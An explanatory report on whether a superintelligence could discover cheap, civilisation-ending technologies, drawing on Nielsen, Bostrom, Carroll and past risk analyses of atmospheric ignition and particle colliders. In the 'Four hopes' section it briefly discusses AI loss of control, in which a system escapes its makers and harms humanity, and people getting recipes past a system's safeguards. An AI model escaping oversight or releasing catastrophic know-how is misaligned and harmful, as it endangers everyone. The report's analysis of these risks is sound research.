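# Could a superintelligence discover dangerous technologies that humans have not found?

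## What is the question, and who raised it?

Scientists understand only part of nature, and advances in understanding have tended to bring both helpful and harmful uses. Relativity and quantum mechanics helped lead to the transistor and many medical advances, but they also led to the hydrogen bomb. People who study existential risk, meaning threats that could plausibly kill every human, worry that the part of nature nobody yet understands includes a technology that is both catastrophic and easy to make. A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that far outperforms able humans at nearly all intellectual work. If someone builds one and uses it for science, it may quickly make discoveries that would have taken people centuries, including any dangerous ones.

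Michael Nielsen, a physicist and co-author of a standard textbook on quantum computing, calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, defines it as a technology that threatens civilisation and is trivial to make, perhaps for any individual with the right knowledge. A fuller version, from Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, specifies a simple and inexpensive procedure that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow. The ease matters as much as the damage, because the leaders of the major powers have been able to wreck civilisation for decades, but only with the resources of a large state. Nobody today knows of a technology that meets both conditions.

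### The urn of inventions

The general worry is much older than the debate about AI. Nielsen quotes two earlier writers. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a 1955 essay called "Can We Survive Technology?", argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them. The astronomer Carl Sagan, writing in 1978, discussed the idea that we see no alien civilisations because technical civilisations always destroy themselves, but he thought such despair was premature. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, has a reading list of later work, including Paul Christiano's "Handling destructive technology" from 2016 and a 2018 post by the economist Robin Hanson.

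The first in-depth analysis that Nielsen knows of is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put one back after drawing it. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because the material for them turned out to be difficult and expensive to produce; by his count, only nine states have them.

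His formal statement is more guarded than the picture. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase stands for the present state of the world, which Bostrom describes by three features:

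- States cannot reliably watch and stop every individual or small group on their territory, even when almost the whole population strongly opposes what the group is doing.
- No dependable mechanism exists for solving problems that need worldwide cooperation, least of all where states see their vital security at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Plenty act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

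He calls this "semi-anarchic" because the lack of control is a matter of degree and exists both between states, which no world authority restrains, and within them, where even the best police don't prevent every murder.

Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation", which is either the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts longer than a decade. As a share of population, the death threshold is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately set these thresholds well short of extinction because he wanted to know what could justify drastic increases in policing and global government, and a smaller catastrophe might do so.

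Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question. He does not argue that it is true, but he says nobody has the evidence to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis also does not predict doom, because its "unless" clause allows for a way to avoid it.

Nielsen sometimes treats the existence of a recipe for ruin and the vulnerable world hypothesis as one claim, but they differ in two ways. First, Bostrom's hypothesis is broader. It also covers military technologies that reward whoever strikes first and profitable industrial processes with ruinous side effects, so a world could be vulnerable without containing a single cheap recipe for ruin. Second, it combines existence with discovery, since it holds that humanity *will* attain the dangerous capabilities if technological development continues. Bostrom's urn metaphor makes the same assumption, since he writes that any black ball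 will eventually come out if we keep drawing. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that this is true of inventions in general. The number of possible arrangements of matter grows exponentially with their size, and he expects most possible technologies to stay undiscovered however much intelligence or computing power is used in the search. If he is right, a dangerous technology could be possible and never be discovered.

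### Two questions in place of one

Nielsen's version of the question, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), separates whether such technologies exist from whether a superintelligence could discover them. He had worked out most of this version before he read Bostrom's paper. He wrote the notes in September 2023 as an imaginary interview because he thought an ordinary essay would imply more confidence than the subject allows.

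Nielsen asks the reader to forget about AI and imagine questioning an all-knowing oracle. One question is whether a simple recipe exists that would let a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, build without arousing suspicion a device that destroys the world. A second version asks for the minimum cost of building such a device. The second may be the better question because its answer is a number instead of a yes or no, and Nielsen later moved in that direction. In *Which Future?* (2026), he drops the true-or-false form of the hypothesis and asks how vulnerable the world is. He treats vulnerability as a spectrum along which humanity moves as technology and institutions change.

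Only after this does the second step come. Suppose that such a recipe could exist. Could a superintelligence find it?

The argument is split into steps partly because debates about superintelligence often stall on what machines can do. People who worry about superintelligence often credit it with godlike powers, and sceptics reasonably reply that no real system will have them. An oracle has unlimited knowledge by stipulation, so that objection doesn't apply, and the first step becomes a question about physics and what people can already build. Anyone who thinks that no recipe exists has to explain what rules it out. Those who think recipes are possible but far beyond the reach of any machine disagree with Nielsen at a different step, and different evidence would change their minds.

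Nielsen initially thought that the answer to the first question depended only on the laws of physics and the current level of technology. He gave this up within three months because whether something can cause a pandemic, for example, depends on the immune systems it encounters, and those are a product of history. A year later he added that the order of invention matters too, because a weapon that arrives before the defence against it poses a different threat from one that arrives after. The oracle would therefore have to know which world the teenager lives in, and in which year. Some recipes might still be so hard to defend against that neither history nor the order of invention would matter, and he calls those "dominant".

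On the second question, Nielsen concedes that the distance between what humans understand and a complete understanding of the universe "seems likely to be (extremely!) large". A superintelligence might therefore speed up science enormously without finding any recipe for ruin in the foreseeable future. Intuitively, though, he is extremely concerned that such recipes exist and that a near-future superintelligence "will be perfectly capable of discovering them".

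Nielsen doesn't spell out there how he gets from the concession to the intuition, and his later essays don't fully explain it either. He says that a detailed argument would mean conveying an entire expert culture, and takes it as a premise that superintelligence will probably hasten the discovery of such recipes. By February 2026 he sounds surer. Their discovery is now what concerns him most about superintelligence, and he calls the prospect "both distressing and very likely", but he leaves the case for a great acceleration of science to another talk. He has a partial excuse for the missing argument and thin evidence, though it doesn't make his conclusion any more likely. Any route to catastrophe that a human can describe in detail is by definition one that didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, and a convincing description would be dangerous to publish.

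### A superintelligence is not an oracle

The answer to the second question depends largely on how capable the system is supposed to be. Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all the intellectual tasks humans do. He limits this to tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and humans are not already near the best possible performance. Poetry is a grey area under the first condition, and noughts and crosses fails the second because any well-prepared person plays it perfectly. The definition emphasizes learning, so such a system could take up a field that was new to it and rank among the leading practitioners a few days later. Nielsen repeats the definition almost unchanged in 2026 and says it implies nothing about whether today's language models are close to superintelligence or far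 from it.

What a superintelligence could discover also depends on its access to the physical world. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) assumes a superintelligence that can act physically as well as think. It would still be limited by physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computational complexity (how much computing a problem requires).

The oracle is assumed to know all the science that anyone could ever do, whereas a superintelligence has to find things out. A superintelligence is also defined by comparison with people, so it could outclass every physicist alive and still know only a small part of what there is to know. Nielsen acknowledges that a superintelligence may "fall vastly short of an omniscient oracle".

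He describes three barriers that might hold a superintelligence back. The intellectual barrier is the difficulty of coming up with the right idea. His example is the family of problems that computer scientists call NP-hard, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. The experimental barrier is the need to observe the world when theory can't supply the answer. No amount of pure theory would reveal, for example, that human bodies are built with DNA. The resource barrier is the need for equipment, materials, energy or money. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, a long-predicted particle, had to build a very large and expensive accelerator.

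### Four hopes

If recipes for ruin are a live possibility, Nielsen argues, then safety rests on four hopes, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. No such recipe exists.
2. If recipes exist, superintelligent systems will not be able to find them.
3. If the systems can find them, safeguards will be so robust that people cannot in practice get the recipes out.
4. If people do get past the safeguards, nobody will be both willing and able to use what they learn.

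Any one of these would be enough if it held completely, but Nielsen has strong doubts about all four. This report focuses on the first two, which concern nature and the limits of discovery. Safeguards and human motives raise a different kind of problem, and the report discusses them where they affect the consequences of a discovery.

The first two hopes are also convenient because they stay the same whoever is in charge. Most discussion of superintelligence and catastrophe has been about loss of control, in which a system escapes its makers and harms humanity while pursuing its own aims. Many people find that story hard to believe and dismiss the danger along with it. Nielsen thinks this is a mistake, because the danger comes from the power the system confers, whether people or machines use it. He had already argued in a 2023 footnote that if a hostile system could use some capability to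 take over the world, a person with an obedient system could probably use the same capability, or something close to it, to do great damage. He also classes loss of control as a special case, in which the superintelligence itself is a kind of recipe for ruin.

This claim is open to dispute if it covers harm in general, since a person with a tool still has to understand the plan and carry it out, and may lose the will to finish. It is hard to fault as a claim about discovery, because who asks for a recipe doesn't affect whether it exists or whether a given system could find it. The third and fourth hopes do depend on who is acting, because Nielsen states both in terms of what humans might learn or do. A system acting for itself would not need to get the recipe past its own safeguards or wait for a human willing to use it.

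## How far is present science from a complete understanding of nature?

Nielsen calls the gap between present knowledge and complete understanding extremely large, but he doesn't measure it. No single number could measure it, because it includes three different kinds of missing knowledge. First, physicists don't know all the fundamental laws, the rules that govern every particle and force. Second, they have worked out only a small share of the consequences of the laws they do know. These consequences include new materials and emergent laws, which are regularities, such as those of fluid flow, that appear only in large systems. Third, contingent facts, such as which molecules human cells use, depend on history, so people have to learn them by observation.

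### Unknown laws

The best theory physicists have combines the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers all known particles and every known force except gravity, with Einstein's general relativity, which covers gravity. Sean Carroll (2021) calls this combination the Core Theory in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*.

The Core Theory is certainly incomplete. Measurements of the faint radiation left over from the early universe indicate that ordinary matter makes up only about 5 per cent of the universe's contents. Roughly 27 per cent is dark matter, which astronomers infer from its gravitational pull on galaxies and light but nobody has identified. The rest is dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion. Physicists also lack a tested theory of quantum gravity, which they would need to describe the centre of a black hole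 or the first moments of the universe.

The range of energies that experiments cannot reach gives a rough measure of how much physics remains untested. The quantum effects of gravity should become strong near the Planck energy, about 10²⁸ electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator yet built, collides protons at a little over 10¹³ electronvolts. New particles or forces could appear at any energy between these two, a range of fifteen orders of magnitude.

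Carroll, a physicist and philosopher, argues that none of them could matter under everyday conditions, which for him include biology, chemistry and technology. He starts from effective field theory, in which physicists write a theory for one range of energies without knowing what happens at higher ones. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024), a physics textbook, gives historical examples. Newton explained the orbits of the planets without knowing their inner structure, and physicists studied the forces that hold atomic nuclei together three decades before anyone thought of quarks. The unknown details affected the larger scale only in limited ways, often through a few constants that people could measure directly.

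Quantum field theory, the framework of the Standard Model, also lets physicists estimate how large an error they make by ignoring what they don't know. Suppose an undiscovered particle takes an energy *M* to produce. At a much lower energy *E*, most of its influence consists of small shifts in constants that experimenters have already measured, and the measured values include those shifts. The remaining effects typically shrink at least as fast as (*E*/*M*)². Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per molecule, so a particle that takes 10¹³ electronvolts to produce would alter them by roughly one part in 10²⁵. This is what Carroll means when he says that each such theory comes with a built-in specification of where it applies.

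Light particles need a separate argument because their effects would not shrink in this way. Carroll uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory that links different processes involving the same particles. If a new particle can bounce off an electron, an electron and its antiparticle can also annihilate and produce the new particle, and the same mathematical expression gives the rate of both processes. Any light particle that pushed on ordinary matter hard enough to affect a living cell should therefore have been detected in colliders already. A particle that interacts very weakly or decays almost at once could have escaped detection, but it would have no noticeable effect on the cell either.

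Experimenters have also searched for unknown long-range forces by hanging weights from fine wires and watching for tiny twists. They have found no new force as strong as gravity down to distances below a tenth of a millimetre, and gravity is so weak that measuring the pull between two household objects takes delicate equipment. Dark matter is also sparse in our part of the galaxy, where the usual estimates of its density imply that the whole Earth contains less than a kilogram of it at any moment.

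The argument is strong but has limits, some of which Carroll points out himself. It assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework. If the framework fails in some untested way, the accuracy estimates derived from it could be wrong too, although no experiment so far suggests this. The argument also covers only the conditions that experimenters have tested, and a superintelligence with enough equipment might create others. Carroll still expects new fundamental physics to yield little technology, because it is hard to build anything with particles that barely interact with ordinary matter or that vanish as soon as they are made.

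The most important limit on Carroll's claim is that it covers only the underlying laws, not what they produce. In 1986 physicists discovered a family of ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than anyone had expected. The ceramics consist of ordinary elements at low energies, and hardly anyone thinks that explaining them requires a new fundamental law, but physicists still don't agree on how they work.

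### Unknown consequences

Chemists have recorded only a tiny fraction of the molecules that could exist. The usual estimate is that about 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules are possible, meaning small ones of the general kind that could serve as medicines. This figure comes from a 1996 review by Regine Bohacek, Colin McMartin and Wayne Guida, who roughly counted the ways to combine up to thirty atoms of a few common elements. The registry kept by CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, now holds more than 290 million substances that chemists have disclosed in the literature and elsewhere. Even if all of them were drug-like, the registry would contain only about one in every 3 × 10⁵¹ possible drug-like molecules.

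The figure of 10⁶⁰ is very uncertain. In 2013 Pavel Polishchuk and colleagues used a different method and estimated about 10³³. Even by that estimate, there would be one registered substance for every 3 × 10²⁴ possible ones.

The number of possible proteins is larger still. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells mostly use twenty kinds. A chain of 100 amino acids, which is short for a protein, therefore has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 10¹³⁰. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could make even one copy of each.

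Counts like these exaggerate how much there is to learn. Most of the chains would do nothing of interest, and a chemist who understands why one molecule falls apart can often dismiss millions of similar ones without making them. The useless share is hard to estimate, but a 2001 experiment provides some evidence. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about six trillion random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random units, for any that would bind to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and estimated that roughly one in 10¹¹ could. If a similar fraction held for chains of 100 units, about 10¹¹⁹ of them would perform this one simple task.

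A machine searching spaces this large would need general rules to guide it. Such rules are hard to derive from the fundamental laws because the amount of calculation usually grows very quickly with the number of particles.

### Unobserved facts

An attempt to build the simplest possible living cell gives the clearest measure of missing facts. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States started with a synthetic bacterial genome of 901 genes and removed genes the organism could do without. In 2016 they announced a cell with 473 genes, fewer than any known natural organism that can grow independently. Although they had designed its genome and assembled it from short pieces of synthetic DNA, they could not assign a specific function to 149 of the genes, almost a third, or place 79 of those in even a broad category, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*.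 Almost all of the 473 genes are necessary for normal growth, so the unexplained ones were not just useless leftovers.

Some biologists thought this result was less mysterious than it sounded. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) argued that researchers could identify many of the functions by asking, as an engineer would, what a working cell requires. *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* adds that a gene unlike any known one can still have a known function, because evolution often produces different structures that do the same thing.

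Ten years later, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, put the share of genes with no known function at about 15 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the 2016 figure of 31 per cent, because the original 149 genes included 84 whose general type of activity the 2016 team could already guess. Only about 65 were completely unexplained, and that number has fallen much more slowly than the percentages suggest. Mushegian and colleagues started with 56 protein-coding genes that earlier work had left without any useful description. They compared the proteins' sequences and computer-predicted shapes with those of known proteins, and proposed functions for about a quarter of them. If all of those proposals are right, around 40 genes remain unexplained, but most of the proposals still need laboratory tests.

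Human genes are better studied, but the research is very uneven. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026), in *Affinage*, used language models to read the abstracts of published papers on 19,293 human protein-coding genes and write an account of how each gene works. The system produced no usable account for 1,896 of them, or 9.8 per cent. UniProt, a standard protein database, also had no substantial description of 1,514 of these. The system will have missed findings that appear only in the body of a paper. When the researchers used full papers for 100 genes, they extracted about 16 per cent more findings, but a second language model did not rate the resulting accounts as better.

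The other 90 per cent are not fully understood, since a gene can have a usable account while most of its roles remain unknown. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured how much information databases held about each human protein between 2013 and 2022, and found that the distribution stayed highly unequal. They cite earlier researchers who attributed this to cautious funding and to scientists' habit of studying proteins they already know how to study. If so, some facts about proteins are missing because few people have looked for them, and a system that directed laboratory work could find the easier ones fairly quickly.

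Scientists know less about life outside the organisms they study most. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* puts the share of genes with unknown functions at 40 to 60 per cent in sequenced microbial DNA. Even in the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, one of the most studied bacteria, about 34 per cent of genes lack experimental evidence of what they do. Biologists have also yet to catalogue many species. In 2011, Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated that there were about 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells, of which about 1.2 million had been catalogued.

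### Is there an end to reach?

People have underestimated before how much of nature remained to be discovered. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson suggested that the underlying principles of physics had probably been found and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place of measurements. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year, Henri Becquerel found radioactivity in 1896, and J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. Lord Kelvin is often credited with a claim like Michelson's, apparently wrongly. In a 1900 lecture he described two problems in physics, which he called "clouds", one about the motion of the Earth through the ether and the other about how heat energy divides among the motions of molecules. Physicists eventually needed relativity and quantum mechanics to solve them.

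Carroll's claim is much narrower than the one Michelson got wrong. He expects new fundamental laws and denies only that they will change the physics of everyday things. Physicists in 1894 also could not explain some ordinary facts, such as why the Sun keeps shining or why atoms form the bonds they do, whereas today nobody can point to an everyday phenomenon that clearly conflicts with the Core Theory. Even so, the episode gives some reason to worry about unknown hazards. Radioactivity was present but undetected in ordinary rocks when Michelson spoke, and about fifty years later the physics that grew out of its discovery produced the atomic bomb.

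The philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubted that science could ever be complete. In *The Limits of Science* (1984), he argued that answers raise new questions. Nobody could ask what an electron's spin was before electrons were discovered, so there is no fixed list of questions for scientists to finish. He also thought that scientists could not recognise the end if they reached it, because discoveries might have stopped only because they had found everything their instruments could detect. The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion more optimistically in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that every solution exposes better problems, so there will always be infinitely more to know. He also holds that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge.

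Steven Weinberg, who helped create the Standard Model, took the other side in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992). He expected physicists to find a small set of final laws one day, though he accepted that much science would remain to be done. Much of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish the laws of nature from their consequences. There may well be few enough fundamental laws for physicists to find them all, even if nobody could be certain that they had. The consequences seem inexhaustible, and even the search for those that matter has no fixed end point, because what matters to people changes as they learn more. "Complete understanding" is therefore best treated as a direction in which science can keep moving. This makes it harder to say how much of the remaining progress a superintelligence might make, but finding one dangerous technology would not require anything close to complete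 understanding.

### The part that matters for hazards

For technologies that are both cheap and catastrophic, the largest part of the gap is probably the unknown consequences of laws that physicists already have. A recipe that a small group could follow has to use obtainable materials and modest amounts of energy, and Carroll's argument is strongest in those conditions. Unknown laws should matter mainly in extreme conditions. Nielsen once asked on Twitter what would happen if a single electron hit the Earth with an energy of 10⁶⁰ electronvolts, far above the Planck energy, and even respondents with relevant physics expertise disagreed. But that electron would carry about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 13 million years, so no small group could attempt the experiment.

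Contingent facts matter more than unknown laws for discovering dangerous technologies, especially in biology, where the harm something does depends on the bodies it affects. But the facts most relevant to human biology are few compared with the possible arrangements of matter. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, while even a short protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. Medical researchers are already collecting many of the missing facts for beneficial purposes, and their findings make it possible to work out more consequences, including harmful ones.

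The size of this part of the gap is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The danger also depends on what share of the undiscovered possibilities is catastrophic, and that share could be zero.

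## Are there cheap, catastrophic technologies still to be found?

Nobody can check directly whether cheap, catastrophic technologies remain to be found. People who think such technologies exist argue from imagined cases and from a few real processes that resemble those cases. Sceptics argue mainly from the fact that Earth has lasted four and a half billion years without an accident of this kind.

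### Imagined and real examples

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". The remark annoyed him, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard then finds he can make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, and some would have worked it out anyway. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

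In reality, a nuclear bomb needs material that is very hard to produce, but nothing physicists knew in 1933 guaranteed this. Nielsen estimates that electricity with the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT would cost about $50,000 at wholesale prices. We are protected because there is no cheap way to turn that electricity into an explosion. The story assumes physics that differs from ours, so it is not evidence that an easy method exists. But it is a useful reminder that scientists could not have known how dangerous the discovery would be until they had made it.

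The story also helps to define "cheap". Bostrom points out that the easier a weapon is to make, the less damage each one has to do to ruin civilisation. If anyone could build a city-destroying bomb in an afternoon, hundreds of people probably would, and together they could ruin civilisation. If each bomb took five people a year to build, most cities might survive. A weapon that spread by itself could be ruinous even if it were that hard to make, because one use would be enough.

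Nielsen's own example is a process that spreads by itself, set in our universe. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin layer of inert magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. Then their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. Magnesium burns so hot that it can strip the oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so the atmosphere sustains the fire and it spreads across the sand. Anyone could start the fire once the inhabitants understood this chemistry, though the idea would have seemed absurd to them before.

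Magnesium does burn in carbon dioxide, but Nielsen made only a few basic checks, not detailed calculations. The planet also has problems that he does not discuss. Magnesium is so reactive that it hardly ever occurs in nature as a pure metal, so it is unclear how a planet would come to be covered in it. Such a planet would probably have lightning and meteorite impacts, and one of these might have started the fire long before anyone evolved who could study chemistry.

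Microbes once changed Earth's whole atmosphere. For roughly the planet's first two billion years, the air contained only traces of oxygen. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago, because microbes called cyanobacteria had evolved a kind of photosynthesis that releases it as waste. Nielsen thinks this very likely poisoned many other organisms and caused a mass extinction, although microbes leave too few fossils to show it directly. The episode is good evidence that a self-spreading process can transform a planet. But the change took millions of years and was a product of evolution, so it gives little support to the idea that a person could build a fast one.

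### Would chance have produced one already?

Many people argue that if a catastrophe were easy to trigger, something would have triggered it by now. The usual test case is Ice-9, a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963). Ice-9 is solid at room temperature, and any liquid water that touches it turns into more Ice-9. A single crystal dropped in the sea would freeze all the oceans.

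Ice-9 also illustrates why a small device would not need to hold enough energy to destroy the world. The crystal would only have to start a change that the water could already undergo, much as a match can start a forest fire without containing the fire's energy.

Chemists know of about twenty crystalline forms of ice. One is called ice IX, but it is harmless and exists only at high pressure and low temperature. According to the argument from chance, water molecules in the oceans have been jostling into every sort of configuration for billions of years, so if any of these could seed Ice-9, the oceans would have frozen solid long ago.

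Nielsen accepts that this makes an accidental Ice-9 very unlikely in, say, the next thousand years, but denies that it is much evidence about a deliberate one. Chance has tried only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange water molecules, and someone who understood water deeply would go straight to the promising arrangements instead of searching at random. Nielsen does not claim that Ice-9 is likely to be possible. He argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from improved understanding that guides a search.

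A toy calculation illustrates how many times molecules in the oceans have rearranged. The oceans contain about 5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules, and each shifts relative to its neighbours roughly once every trillionth of a second. If the oceans are four billion years old, or a little over 10¹⁷ seconds, that gives about 10⁷⁶ molecular rearrangements since they formed.

Suppose a seed crystal consists of *n* molecules, each of which has to point in one particular direction. A molecule in ordinary ice can point in six directions, so *n* molecules have 6ⁿ possible combinations, which exceeds the oceans' 10⁷⁶ tries when *n* reaches 98. The chance that the oceans would ever have produced a specified arrangement of 100 molecules, a cluster about one and a half nanometres across, is around 1 per cent. For 200 molecules, it is less than one in 10⁷⁹. Neighbouring molecules restrict one another, however, and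 the chemist Linus Pauling estimated that this leaves only about 1.5 choices per molecule in ordinary ice. Even then, the number of combinations would exceed the number of tries at about 430 molecules.

The calculation is seriously flawed because crystals do not form by random alignment. The same reasoning would imply that ordinary ice almost never forms. In very cold pure water, a new ice crystal has to reach a few hundred molecules before it tends to grow instead of melting, yet ponds freeze every winter. Water molecules attract one another into low-energy arrangements, so small clusters with the right structure keep appearing, and specks of dust help some of them grow. Ice-9 would have to be more stable than liquid water at room temperature to spread, and the forces that made it stable would also help it form. The fact that the oceans have not turned into Ice-9 is therefore much stronger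 evidence against it than the count of random arrangements suggests.

Even so, a stable crystal can go undiscovered for a while. In 1998, two years after the HIV drug ritonavir went on sale, it began to crystallise in a more stable and much less soluble form that its manufacturer had not known about. Tiny seeds of the new form spread through the factories, and for a time the company could not make the old one. But chemists had been making ritonavir for only a few years, and in minute quantities compared with the ocean, so a more stable form had far less chance to appear than it has had with water.

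The argument from chance is weaker when a technology requires steps that are unlikely to happen naturally. A uranium deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago, but geologists know of no deposit that ever exploded like a bomb. People detonated a nuclear bomb within seven years of discovering fission. A bomb requires someone to purify materials and assemble them in a way that natural processes tend not to.

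Some people make the same argument about evolution, which searches much better than chance because it keeps improvements and builds on them. But evolution keeps only changes that help an organism to reproduce at each step, so it does not produce designs whose intermediate stages are useless. It can also be slow. An observer 2.5 billion years ago could have argued that no organism would ever fill the air with a poisonous gas, since none had done so since life began. Cyanobacteria later did this by producing oxygen, which was toxic to many of the organisms then alive.

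The argument from chance therefore gives good reason to doubt hazards that natural processes would readily produce, but little reason to doubt those that need purification, assembly or a long series of deliberate steps. Nielsen is right that a directed search can reach possibilities that chance has not, but he has no evidence that any of them would be catastrophic.

### Fears that physicists have tested

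When someone has named a specific danger, physicists can sometimes do better than general arguments. In 1942, while working on the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later said that he never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

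Teller wrote up the fuller analysis with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test, which did not ignite the atmosphere. They asked whether the nuclei of nitrogen, the most worrying ingredient of air, could fuse fast enough to keep a reaction going. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region would have to produce energy faster than it lost it. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons emit radiation, which passes through the air and escapes. The three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming a very high rate of fusion when nuclei met.

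Even on these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The report, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". At about 100 billion degrees, far hotter than the bombs then under consideration could make a large volume of air, losses were only about 1.6 times gains. A further effect, in which electrons pass energy to light, would widen this margin.

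The report ends cautiously, mentioning a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent regards the analysis as a fairly definitive refutation, but he is more doubtful about a number that often accompanies the story. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the risk of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure.

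Particle colliders raised a similar worry. Critics feared that a collision might create a small black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A third fear was vacuum decay, in which space would fall into a more stable state and the change would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light.

In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered the fear of vacuum decay by pointing to cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Their natural collisions, some far more energetic than those in any accelerator, have been happening for billions of years without causing vacuum decay. But a cosmic ray usually hits a particle that is almost at rest, so less of its energy goes into the collision. A cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the Large Hadron Collider. Many have more than that, and the most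 energetic ones detected produce collisions about fifty times as energetic as the collider's. CERN's 2008 safety review estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete Large Hadron Collider programmes on Earth.

The two kinds of collision also differ because anything created by a cosmic ray keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas a head-on collision in a machine could leave a slow object that stayed. Physicists have dealt with this by looking at other bodies. In 2000 Robert Jaffe and colleagues argued that the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield its surface from heavy cosmic-ray nuclei, would no longer exist in its present form if such collisions made dangerous strangelets. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano later used white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes.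 Astronomers can see many of these stars that have survived to a great age.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a different flaw in 2005. Even if planet-destroying disasters were common, every observer would be on a planet that had escaped them, so the survival of the Earth is weaker evidence than it looks. They avoided the problem by considering when planets form. If natural processes often destroyed planets, most observers would live early in the history of the universe. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years.

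### What if the argument is wrong?

These arguments make a collider disaster extremely unlikely, but a very small number can give false confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that a scientist who calculates a probability has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe X also has to include the chance that the argument A is flawed:

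P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, an apparently solid report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

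A one in a thousand chance of serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of a medical database which estimated that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers. Errors can enter through the underlying theory, the model of the particular case or the arithmetic. Weapons physicists made an error of this sort in 1954, when a test they expected to yield 6 megatons yielded 15.

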